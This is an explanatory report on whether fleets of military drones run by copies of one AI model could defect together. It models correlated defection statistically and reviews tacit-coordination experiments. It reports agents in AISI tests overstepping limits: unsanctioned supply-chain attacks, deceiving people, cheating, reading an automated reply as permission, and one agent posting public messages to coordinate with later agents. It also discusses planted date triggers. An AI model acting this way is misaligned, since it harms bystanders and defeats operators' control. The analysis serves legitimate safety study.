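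The gap is so wide because the administration wanted to pay for much of its defence request through a separate $350 billion package. It planned to use reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. The House committee called this approach "risky and uncoordinated". Senator Mitch McConnell said it was safe to conclude that no such bill would pass, according to Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Unveil $1.07 Trillion FY '27 Defense Bill*. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that without the package "We just won't be able to buy as much or move as fast", according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make 'Tradeoffs' For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*. He might still protect cheap autonomous weapons at the expense of costlier ones, so the drone fleet may not shrink in proportion to the lost funding.

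The American military is consolidating its management of uncrewed systems faster than it is consolidating their funding. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 29 June, puts one office in charge of nearly all American programmes for uncrewed systems, including their autonomy and swarming software. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, which should be operational by 1 October 2027 (ExecutiveGov, 2026). It is separate from the smaller, similarly named body that SOUTHCOM, the American command for Latin America, set up in April (SOUTHCOM, 2026).

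A single office could still use more than one model. The memo requires common technical standards and *open architecture*, which means designing systems so that parts from different makers fit together. This makes it easier to replace one company's software with another's after a fault, but also easier to install a single successful program on everything. Major programmes have had to use modular open designs since 2019, but an official at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, says the Pentagon is lagging.

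For now, the Army is buying autonomy software from several companies. It gave Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI contracts worth about $15.5 million in total to fit their rival software to the same type of infantry vehicle, according to Defense Daily's *Forterra, Overland AI, Scout AI Nab Army Contracts For Autonomous Ground Vehicles*. It picked a fourth company for heavy logistics trucks, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*. Including Shield AI, which supplies software for aircraft, there are at least five suppliers. Vehicles with the same supplier's software will also run different versions whenever only some of them have been updated.

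This variety may not last. The U.S. Army's *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* raises the possibility of transferring whatever works on the infantry vehicle to other ground vehicles. The Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026) lists common software and common control among its aims. An army that standardises on the winner of a competition would go from several models to one, for sensible reasons of cost and training.

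### One operator for a mixed fleet

Variety among vehicles offers less protection if they all take tasks from one orchestrator. The Pentagon is trying to build one. In January 2026, DIU, the DAWG and the Navy opened a prize contest worth up to $100 million for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator that would turn a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for many kinds of vehicle (DIU, 2026). The organisers wanted it to be "vehicle-agnostic", meaning that it would work with drones from any manufacturer. One sample command, for uncrewed boats (USVs), was "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east".

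The contest runs in rounds of increasing difficulty, and companies that fail a round drop out. Later rounds cover sharing information about targets and, in the Pentagon's phrase, "launch to termination". By November, evaluators had run live tests of how well entries integrated different vehicles and reduced the operator's workload, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, but the Pentagon was withholding results until the contest ended. DIU expected to make several awards, so more than one orchestrator could enter service.

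An orchestrator can be software that assigns the nearest suitable boat to each task by a fixed rule, as a taxi dispatch system does, rather than a trained model. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* notes that command products such as Anduril's Lattice already let operators give autonomous systems high-level tasks without being built around plain-language commands. Whether the orchestrator could hold a goal therefore depends on what kind of software the winning companies use for it.

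### The objection that weapon software is too narrow

Most software in fielded weapons appears incapable of having goals. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the Zaporizhzhia drone as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". The description also fits the other recognition systems, and nobody has published evidence that Hivemind is anything more. If weapon fleets could run only such programs, condition 2 would fail and the remaining danger would be the mass fratricide that Scharre describes.

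The objection that weapon software is too narrow to have a misaligned goal is weaker for higher-level military systems that use language models. A language model trained on a large part of the internet has learned about armies, orders, coups and the shutdown of AI systems, and it can make plans. It therefore has the kind of broad understanding that Christiano's argument requires, so narrowness doesn't rule out a misaligned goal. Being able to have such a goal isn't evidence of having one, and there is no public evidence that any military language model does.

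Narrow software in the drones under an orchestrator could even increase the danger, because a drone that cannot form its own aims also cannot recognise a treasonous order. If the orchestrator sends a properly formatted command to bomb a friendly base, the drone will obey, and there is no sergeant or pilot in between who could refuse.

The companies and officials involved have tried to keep language models out of that position. People familiar with the work told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would turn spoken commands into digital instructions in the contest, but would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or choose targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition*. OpenAI did not enter its own bid and called its involvement cursory. Some defence officials were alarmed at the idea of chatbots in weapons platforms and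 wanted to limit generative AI to translation.

Translation is a safer role than planning, but every order still passes through the model. If the model turned "5 kilometers east" into 50, the boats could not detect the error. How much harm it could do depends on whether the commander sees the translated order before it takes effect, and whether the next program accepts only a short list of permitted instructions. The two roles may also be hard to keep separate. A diagram in one bid places OpenAI's software in a box marked "Orchestrator", between the human and the machines, although a different company, Noda AI, is to supply the software that controls the drones.

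Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and xAI have not accepted the same limit and are reportedly working on the entire project, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, asked the Pentagon for guarantees that its AI would not be used to control autonomous weapons without adequate human oversight, and the Pentagon rejected them. ARI cites reports that American forces used Claude in the war against Iran, inside Maven, a system that picks out possible targets for human analysts to judge. Claude, a general model, was thus already part of the process for selecting targets, though it did not steer the weapons.

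Scout AI, an Army supplier, has gone furthest in public towards using general models both to direct vehicles and to run aboard them. TechSpot describes a closed military test in California in which someone entered a command into the company's Fury Orchestrator. A model with more than 100 billion parameters, or weights, planned the mission and delegated it to models with about 10 billion parameters each, which ran on a ground vehicle and on drones. The smaller models issued their own commands to the driving and flight software, and a drone found the target and destroyed it with explosives. According to *An AI Brain to Control an Army of Robots*, Scout AI also has an $11 million Pentagon contract for an orchestrator called Ox.

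This demonstration, by one company with a handful of vehicles, is the closest known match to the thousand drones of the example. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* explains that Fury uses a *vision-language-action model*, which turns video and a written instruction into commands for the robot. Developers make such a model by *fine-tuning* an existing general model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, here instructions matched with camera images and records of robot movements. A weapon built this way starts out with whatever the general model had learned, including any disposition the general model's developers missed.

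Fine-tuning also makes it harder to count independent suppliers. At least two of the successful bids in the orchestrator contest incorporate OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI says its partners chose its open-source model, whose weights anyone can download and modify. The Pentagon could award contracts to both teams, believing it had bought two independent systems, and receive two modified versions of the same model. How similar they would be depends on what each company's further training changed.

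## Why copies of one model share a goal but do not always act alike

A model's weights determine how likely it is to take each action given an input, and every copy has the same weights. Copies that share a goal would behave alike in the same circumstances. In practice, their similarity depends on how much their circumstances differ and how much chance affects their actions.

### One map, many inputs

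Suppose a drone loses radio contact with its operator, and the model it shares with the other drones assigns a 97 per cent probability to flying home, 2 per cent to circling and 1 per cent to attacking the nearest base. These invented numbers apply only to one exact set of inputs. A second drone may lose contact within sight of a base, while the first is far out at sea. Its operator may have worded the last order differently, and after a year of service its memory may hold a different record of missions. Any of these differences can change the probabilities.

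Even with identical inputs, the drones may act differently, depending on how the software picks an action. If it picks at random in proportion to each action's probability, about ten of 1,000 drones in this situation will attack. If it always picks the most probable action, all 1,000 will fly home.

Removing the randomness can also cause more copies to make the same mistake. In Small Wars Journal's example of a misidentified tank, the targeting model is 89 per cent confident that a friendly T-72 is hostile. If the weapon fires whenever confidence exceeds 80 per cent, every copy that receives that image will fire, whereas about 89 per cent would fire if each copy chose randomly with that probability.

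A *disposition* is what a model tends to do in given circumstances, including ones it has never been in. A model might be disposed to attack a base after six hours without radio contact. If no drone has ever been out of contact that long, nobody will have seen the attack. Suppose 40 drones in a fleet of 1,000 lose contact for six hours and attack, while the other 960 keep obeying orders. All 1,000 have the same disposition, so the obedience of the 960 is no evidence that they are safer than the 40.

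Copies with the same goal in their weights can still favour different outcomes. A goal of defeating a particular government gives every copy the same aim, but a goal that refers to the copy itself, such as "keep this vehicle in service", gives each copy a different one. Two copies with that goal could compete for the last spare battery.

Agents with the same goal may still fail to cooperate. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call this *miscoordination* in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, and they list incompatible strategies as one form of it. They list "homogeneity and correlated failures" as a separate risk. Developers have an economic incentive towards homogeneity because training is expensive and copying is easy, so they can spread the cost of one model over millions of copies.

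### A thousand drones with ten defectors on average

As with shared software faults, the average rate of defection is a poor guide to the danger to a fleet. Suppose each of 1,000 drones has a 1 per cent chance of defecting during an operation. That figure accounts for everything the army does not know, including whether the model is flawed. The expected number of defectors is then ten, but this average can arise in at least three ways.

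- **Independent drones.** The number of defectors will usually be between 4 and 16, and the chance of 30 or more is below one in a million.
- **All-or-none flaw.** There is a 1 per cent chance that the model is flawed and every copy defects.
- **Half-the-fleet flaw.** There is a 2 per cent chance that the model is flawed, and each copy of a flawed model defects with probability one half, depending on its own inputs and the random draw. About 500 drones then defect. Otherwise none do.

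| Case | Average number of defectors | Standard deviation | Chance of 100 or more defectors | Chance that a second drone defects, given that one has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent drones | 10 | 3.1 | practically zero | 1% |
| All-or-none flaw | 10 | 99.5 | 1% | 100% |
| Half-the-fleet flaw | 10 | 70.0 | 2% | 50% |

The standard deviation measures how far the number typically differs from its average. Only the two fleets with a shared flaw could lose hundreds of drones at once. In the half-the-fleet case, individual variation halves the size of a disaster but also makes one twice as likely, because the average is fixed at ten.

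The last column shows what a commander could conclude from a single defection. If the drones are independent, one defection is no reason to distrust the others, but if they share the all-or-none flaw, it means the rest are defecting too.

### The correlation between two copies

A short calculation covers all three cases. Let T be the probability that a copy defects, which is the same for every copy. The army does not know how training turned out, so T is a random variable. Given T, the copies act independently. Let m be the mean of T, which is 0.01 here.

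Two copies both defect with probability E[T²], the mean of T squared. If they were unrelated, the probability would be m². The difference, E[T²] − m², is the variance of T, and it is also the covariance between the two copies' actions. Each copy either defects or does not, so the variance of its action is m(1 − m). The correlation between two copies is the covariance divided by this variance:

ρ = Var(T) / (m(1 − m)).

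For independent drones, T is always 0.01, so its variance and the correlation are both 0. With the all-or-none flaw, T is 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. Its variance is 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0099, which equals m(1 − m), so the correlation is 1. With the half-the-fleet flaw, T is 0.5 with probability 0.02 and otherwise 0. The mean of T² is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, so the variance is 0.005 − 0.0001 = 0.0049 and the correlation is 0.0049 / 0.0099, or about 0.49.

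Now let D be the number of defectors among N drones. Its variance is the sum of N individual variances and N(N − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of drones, which comes to

Var(D) = N m(1 − m)(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

For 1,000 drones this gives 9.9, 9,900 and about 4,905, and the square roots are the standard deviations in the table.

Because the formula multiplies the correlation by N − 1, even a weak correlation has a large effect in a large fleet. At ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation for 1,000 drones is 10.4, more than three times its value for independent drones. For ten drones, the same correlation raises the standard deviation by only about 4 per cent. A trial with ten drones would therefore be very unlikely to detect a correlation that could have a large effect in a fleet of 1,000.

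The calculation gives every copy the same T. Real drones are in different places and have different memories, which usually lowers the correlation, though an event that all of them observe would make their inputs more alike and raise it again. The calculation also assumes that no copy responds to what another has done.

### Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs

Nobody has published a measurement of how often armed drones defect. The closest evidence comes from tests of AI *agents*, language models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Each run starts a fresh copy of the model, so 40 runs of one model are a little like a fleet of 40 drones.

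In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

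The rate of unsanctioned action differed sharply between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such action in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 per cent), and the other five models in none of their 44. Runs of the same model also differed, as AISI identified no such action in the other 34 runs of Mythos 5.

The inputs account for some of this variation. AISI had left the internet open so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks in scope and several systems that were not, but did not say how agents could use the open internet. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that no solution existed within the permitted scope, which gave those copies a reason to go further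 that the others lacked. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents overstepped even with the instructions they needed. The totals combine both kinds of run, so they don't show how much of the variation came from the prompt and how much from chance.

The runs were not independent, either. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, which later agents found and used. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions but says they arose mainly from one sustained effort by a single agent. If the 43 runs had been independent, 9 out of 43 would fit a true rate of anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent, but the links between runs make the uncertainty larger than that.

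The correlation formula leaves out this kind of influence. The agents had no private channel, but what one wrote in a public place became an input to the next agent. Copies that start out independent can become correlated in this way, and drones could too if one left data on a shared map or mission log that the others read.

### Attacks in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs

AISI followed up the incident with simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (2026) describes an evaluation with 100 scenarios. In each, a model is given a cybersecurity challenge, and the evaluation records whether it attacks parties unrelated to the challenge through a *supply-chain attack*, which targets software that other people's systems depend on. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes a similar test with 90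 scenarios, run before OpenAI released the model.

Astra completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The attacks involved no live systems. AISI ran the tests with the cyber safeguards off, and thinks they would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. It also set the models to their maximum reasoning effort for most runs.

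Most scenarios began with a *compaction message*, a summary that replaces the full record of an agent's earlier work when that record grows too long for the model to take in. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* says that such messages played a part in the July incident. The summary serves as the copy's memory, so two copies with the same weights can start the same task with different accounts of what they have done and what they are allowed to do. After a year of service, each drone in a fleet of a thousand might have a different summary.

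Instructions also affected the outcome but did not determine it. When AISI rewrote them to limit the scope to the listed, local parts of the environment, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Astra also often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that Astra sometimes took this reply as approval, even in runs where it had reasoned that the reply was probably automated. Copies of one model had asked a similar question, received the same kind of answer and interpreted it differently.

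The average attack rate of 29.2 per cent does not show how many copies in a fleet would attack together. If Astra attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs in every scenario, about 292 of 1,000 copies facing the same scenario will attack, give or take 14. If it always attacks in 29.2 per cent of the scenarios and never in the rest, either all 1,000 will attack or none will. Both patterns give the same average, and the real one is probably somewhere between them.

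To find out whether copies tend to attack together, researchers could run each scenario many times and count how often two runs of the same scenario both end in an attack. With an average attack rate of 29.2 per cent, this would happen in about 8.5 per cent of pairs (0.292²) if the scenario made no difference, and in 29.2 per cent if the scenario fully determined the outcome. This count would be more useful for the question than the average attack rate.

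### The same model in other tests

A model's rate of misconduct changes so much between tests that no single figure can represent T. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that in AISI's separate study of cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. AISI counted as cheating any out-of-scope or expressly prohibited action taken to achieve the task's goal. Every model it tested sometimes did this, so copies of models from different companies may share a tendency without sharing weights.

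OpenAI's figures reverse AISI's ranking. In a test quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent. Depending on the test, Sol overstepped in about 3, 6, 13 or 48 per cent of runs. These figures don't contradict one another, because the tests counted different acts under different conditions. But they show that a rate measured in one setting is a poor prediction for another, so even a rate of zero calls for caution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks. Six days after publication, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

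A very low average rate of misconduct can also come from a few circumstances in which misconduct is common. Anthropic knew of four incidents in which its models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, and it searched the records of its own evaluations for similar behaviour. Claude reviewed 9.2 million records that showed signs of internet access and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, a rate of less than one in two million. But all four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, where the models had been told they had no internet access and a misconfiguration had connected them anyway. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to what 1,000 copies would do if all of them were placed in that misconfigured test. The search could also have missed anything that Claude models are all disposed to overlook, because it relied on Claude to judge their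 behaviour.

### From a rate to a goal

AISI's results are good evidence of a shared tendency among copies of the same model. Mythos 5 overstepped far more often than the other six models in the same exercise, and Astra did so more often than its two predecessors in the same simulation. Some of these differences may be due to chance or to different prompts, especially in the small July sample, but the most natural explanation is that training left some models more prone than others to overstep the limits of a task.

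It is much harder to conclude that any of them has a lasting goal of its own. AISI attributes the July incident to the agent trying to complete its assigned task. The agent kept looking for ways to do so, some of which involved deceiving people. This behaviour is dangerous, and a drone that attacked bystanders to finish its mission might kill many people, but its aim would still come from the task. A misaligned goal that could turn a fleet against its operators would have to persist when the task changed, and lead copies to pursue the same outcome even at the expense of the assigned task. An experiment could look for such a goal by giving copies a series of unrelated tasks and checking whether they keep steering towards the same outcome, which can't be learned by counting how often they overstep on one kind of task.

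AISI also cannot yet say when the July agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test. According to AISI, the main limitation of the September results is that a model may behave differently if it notices signs of a simulation. An agent that attacks a developer it believes is fictional is breaking the rules of an exercise, but it would not necessarily attack a real developer.

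None of the measured rates is close to unanimity. Mythos 5 stayed within bounds in about four runs out of five, and Astra completed no attack in about seven out of ten. But chance may not always divide the copies. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports on a test in which AISI assigned the models an attack on a simulated company network. Astra succeeded in all 11 of its uninterrupted runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. However, a setup error started the models further inside the network than AISI intended, and the samples are small. A model with a true success rate of 76 per cent would have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in all 11 runs.

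Even so, copies of the model that split over unsanctioned attacks all did the same thing when they were assigned the attack. An agent works in many steps and can try again after a failure, so two copies can take different steps and still reach the same outcome. Random draws affect the outcome less when the copies strongly pursue a particular one. If a weapon model had a strong and lasting goal that favoured defection, the fleet would probably be closer to the all-or-none case than AISI's rates for unsanctioned attacks suggest.

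An assignment also gives every copy a time to begin, whereas a goal acquired by accident in training may not. Suppose every drone in a fleet of 1,000 will eventually defect, but each has an independent 1 per cent chance of starting on any given day. About ten would defect on the first day, which would give the army a reason to ground the rest. If the army did nothing, about 63 per cent would have defected by the hundredth day.

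## How copies could choose the same moment and action without messages

Copies that exchange no messages could still choose the same moment and action in two ways. With a *common cue*, many copies observe the same event or data, such as a declaration of war or a date, and it triggers the same decision in each. No copy needs to know that the others exist. With a *focal point*, each copy tries to predict which option the others will choose and picks the one that stands out.

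Coordinating through common cues requires less of a model, and the evidence for it is stronger. The experiments all tested language models on harmless choices, such as naming a colour, so their relevance to weapons needs a separate argument.

### A date, a declaration of war or a lost radio link

The computers on the F-22 fighters failed when the aircraft crossed the international date line. Their position was the common cue, and no goal was involved. In a fleet run by copies of an AI with a misaligned goal, the copies would all be disposed to defect in the same circumstances, and a common cue would put all of them in those circumstances at once.

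Some cues would reach a fleet more evenly than others. A date reaches every drone with a working clock at the same instant, even under jamming, although a drone switched off in a crate would miss it. News of a declaration of war reaches a drone only if someone passes it on, perhaps in a new order or mission file, which could take hours or days. A jammer cuts off only the drones within its range. If the disposition is to attack after six hours without contact, each drone starts its countdown when it loses its own link, so the drones could attack at different times.

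Sudden changes make better cues than gradual ones. Suppose each copy defects once it thinks the army has a 70 per cent chance of losing the war, and the true chance rises by one percentage point a day. The copies see different reports, so each one's estimate is off by a fixed error, with a standard deviation of five points across the fleet. Half of the copies will have defected by the day the true chance reaches 70 per cent. But in a fleet of 1,000, about 23 will have defected ten days before that, and the first probably about 16 days before, which gives the army ample warning. If instead the capital falls and the true chance jumps from 50 to 90 per cent overnight, nearly every copy crosses the threshold on the same day.

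There is no obvious reason why training would tie defection to a calendar date. A model that acquired a goal by accident would more plausibly defect when events improve its chances of achieving that goal, such as the wars and disasters in Christiano's essay. Someone planting a trigger on purpose, as in the secret loyalties Forethought describes, could reasonably choose a date. Still, a date can sometimes control a model's choices without anyone intending it.

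### One identifier shown to four copies

In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed copies of one model in groups of four. Each agent was a separate call to the model and chose, without contact with the others, whether to participate in a round. The group's goal was for one-third of its members to participate, and its loss was (f − 1/3)², where f is the fraction that participated. In some versions, the prompt contained an identifier, a random 128-bit number irrelevant to the task.

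When all four agents saw the same identifier, 91 per cent of the groups running OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and 88 per cent of those running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash were unanimous. If the agents had chosen independently at the same average rates, 19 and 22 per cent of the groups, respectively, would have been unanimous. When each agent had a private identifier instead, the average loss was between 0.041 and 0.051, close to the 0.056 expected if each of the four agents participated independently with probability one-third.

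Unanimity raised the loss in this task to about 0.2, worse than the 0.111 the groups would have scored if no agent had ever participated. The agents therefore did the same thing because they had the same input, not because matching improved their score. This result is good evidence for common cues but no evidence for focal points.

Tests of single agents suggest how this happened. Both models behaved as though they converted the identifier into a fraction between 0 and 1 and participated if the fraction was below one-third. This works like rolling a die and gives sensible results when each agent has its own identifier, but agents that share an identifier all get the same roll. Ezaki and colleagues describe only the models' behaviour and do not claim to know what happens inside them. GPT-6 Sol followed the rule only with reasoning switched on, which made it work through intermediate steps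 before answering.

The date affected the copies' choices through a common type of identifier that begins with the time of its creation. Four such identifiers created in the same millisecond differ but start with the same digits, which in 2026 put the fraction far below one-third. Participation rose to 95 per cent for GPT-6 Sol and 93 per cent for Gemini. Copies with different inputs could still make the same choice if those inputs fell on the same side of a threshold.

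In a further test, Ezaki and colleagues varied the creation date and the target fraction. With a target of 1 in 145, identifiers from January 2016 and September 2026 fall below the threshold and those from January 2036 fall above it. At that target, the rule would have every copy participate until about mid-2031 and none after that. The cutoff date is a by-product of how the identifier stores time. Across all dates and targets, GPT-6 Sol participated in 95 per cent of cases below the threshold and 0.5 per cent of cases above it.

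If each copy independently has the same probability of giving the usual answer to a shared identifier, 91 per cent unanimity among four agents implies that this probability is about 97.7 per cent. A fleet of 1,000 would then almost never be unanimous, but about 977 copies would make the same choice. For a military takeover, that would be nearly as bad as all 1,000 doing so.

But the effect depended heavily on details of the prompt. When the field containing the shared identifier was named as a record's identifier instead of an agent's, the share of GPT-6 Sol's groups that were unanimous fell to 59 per cent, and Gemini mostly stopped participating. A third model, GPT-6 Luna, was unanimous in only 33 per cent of groups even under the original name. When agents saw both a shared identifier and one of their own, they mostly used their own, and the loss returned to near its level with private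 identifiers. Drones normally have their own serial numbers and positions, so a shared number in their orders might have little effect.

Instructing agents to choose at random and independently of one another only partly prevented them from making the same choice. GPT-6 Sol groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous 61 per cent of the time, against an expected 18 per cent, and Gemini groups were unanimous 69 per cent of the time, against an expected 40 per cent. A shared identifier could also lead models from different companies to the same answer. In an exploratory comparison, GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini models gave matching answers in 91 to 95 per cent of cases, compared with 53 per cent expected by chance. Ezaki and colleagues did not test mixed-model groups, models with hostile aims, or prompts that openly stated a date.

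### Focal points

When no common cue calls for the same response, agents who want to match may have to guess one another's choices. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such problems in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one, two people who cannot talk each name heads or tails and win a prize if they name the same side. Nothing in the rules favours either side, yet people usually succeed by naming heads.

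*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who must pick the same number between 1 and 100. If they picked at random, they would match 1 per cent of the time. People do much better because many choose 1, 50 or 100.

Copies of one model have a further advantage, because one copy's favourite answer is likely to be its partner's favourite too. The *agreement rate* is the probability that two independent agents give the same answer. For two copies with the same prompt, it is the sum of the squares of the answers' probabilities. A model that answers "blue" 80 per cent of the time and "red" 20 per cent has an agreement rate of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the software removed all randomness, the two copies would always match, even if they were trying to differ.

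### Matching and differing in pairs

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities in 16 language models and 301 people. Subjects answered 12 open-ended questions, such as naming a city or a flower, under three sets of instructions. In the picking treatment, any valid answer was accepted. In the matching treatment, subjects earned a reward only for giving the same answer as an unknown partner, and in the differing treatment only for giving a different one. Each model answered each question 50 times per treatment, with no memory of its previous answers.

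| Treatment | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Matching | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differing | 3.5% | 27% | 9% |

Most of the copies' agreement came without any effort to match. They agreed 58 per cent of the time when matching earned no reward, and 72 per cent of the time when it did.

Some of that increase came from a search for focal points. The models gave the number 1 in 5.8 per cent of answers when asked for any positive number, and in 78.8 per cent when they needed to match. Where they wrote out their reasoning, they often discussed which answer would stand out. But one of Anthropic's Claude models agreed with itself less often when trying to match (79 per cent of cases) than when picking freely (89 per cent), presumably because it sometimes abandoned its first answer after more reasoning.

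The agreement rate between pairs of copies also limits how a whole fleet could divide. If p is the share of copies that choose the most popular answer, two copies both choose it with probability p², so the agreement rate is at least p². Whatever one copy chooses, the other matches it with probability at most p, so the agreement rate is at most p. An agreement rate of 72 per cent therefore means that between 72 and 85 per cent of copies give the most popular answer. If a fleet of 1,000 drones agreed on a target as often as these models agreed on words, between 720 and 850 of them would go to the same one.

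Different models agreed less often, but still more often than people did. Pairs of them matched in 53 per cent of cases on average, probably because they had learned from much of the same text. Some pairs came from the same company, so models from separate suppliers may match somewhat less often. A fleet with several suppliers would lose some, but by no means all, of its ability to converge on a focal point.

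Copies were much worse than people at giving different answers. Copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B did worst, agreeing 93 per cent of the time although they earned a reward only for differing. The models had alternatives, since they could list many valid answers when asked. When told to write such a list and pick from it at random, copies agreed only 12 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent when simply told to differ.

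Ballestero and colleagues tested two variations that bear on how similar the copies' situations have to be. In one, they told the models that their partner was an identical copy, which raised agreement in the matching treatment by 1.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. In the other, they gave each copy a different persona, with an age, occupation and education taken from one of the human subjects. This made the models' answers more like people's, but the main differences remained. A year of separate missions might change a drone's inputs far more than a few lines of biography would.

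### When the obvious answer is not obvious to a model

People coordinate better than language models on some questions. Aharon and colleagues gave models two sets of multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

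One Nottingham question offered a choice of champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People trying to coordinate overwhelmingly chose money, and two picked at random would agree about 87 per cent of the time. The models most often chose chocolate and agreed about 54 per cent of the time. They agreed slightly more often, 56 per cent of the time, when simply told to pick a prize. On a question about four American states and the Canadian province of Ontario, people converged on Florida, while the models tended to choose the first option listed. This did not help them coordinate because Aharon and colleagues had shuffled the order.

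OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B can run at low, medium or high reasoning effort, but it showed no clear improvement at the higher settings and sometimes did worse. It often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option anyway. In a question about years, it sometimes chose 1978 at high effort, because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league that year, instead of the more obvious 2000. A reasoning model can find many reasons to call an option special, and two copies may settle on different ones.

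These results are weaker evidence about identical copies than they appear. The main comparison pools seven models from three developers, so many of the pairs consist of different models. Agreement did improve within a single family of models. According to the paper's text, people still did better on the Nottingham questions, but in its table Meta's Llama models scored 2.50 when told to coordinate, against 2.18 for people. On a question with five options, those scores correspond to agreement rates of 50 and 44 per cent. The family results also combine several versions of a model, which would have different weights. The experiment suggests that a focal point for people, or for one model, may not be one for another model.

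In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had models play a coordination game with levers. One lever paid slightly more than the others, and another had a big red arrow pointing to it. Either feature could serve as a focal point. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher-paying lever, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six of its runs. Each model was consistent, but the two would have failed to match each other.

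Weapons may offer focal points that the quiz questions lacked. If an orchestrator sends every drone the same target list in the same order, the first item stands out for all of them, and the habit that hurt the models on shuffled questions would then help. Aharon and colleagues also had models use maps to predict where a missing hiker would be found. Telling the models to consider salient features of the terrain helped only when the hiker had been found near such a feature. The test measured distance from the hiker, not agreement between copies, so it doesn't show whether a thousand drones would pick the same target.

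### Larger groups and different views

Choosing one word from a common vocabulary is an easy form of coordination, and copies do worse when they have to take different roles. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had 13 models play single-round games against copies of themselves. They told each copy that the others ran the same model but allowed no communication. They compared the results with a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A score of 0 matched the worst equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy, 1 was the best joint result, and −1 was the worst.

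In two-player games, the two most advanced models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the benchmark in nearly every type of game. Gemini reached the best joint result in five of the seven types. Smaller models did reasonably well when the players gained by choosing the same action, but several scored below −0.5 when the players gained by choosing different actions, because both copies tended to make the same choice. The experiment rotated the action labels so that a habit of taking the first option would not be mistaken for coordination.

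Groups of four to six did worse. In one game, two teams gained when similar shares of their members chose each action. The shares would have been equal if everyone had chosen the same action, yet eight of the 11 models tested scored below the benchmark. The best score was 0.13, which two models achieved with two available actions, but one of them fell to −0.12 with three. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two advanced models out of the team games to save money, and the others had at most 14 billion parameters, so it is still unclear whether a stronger model could coordinate a larger group.

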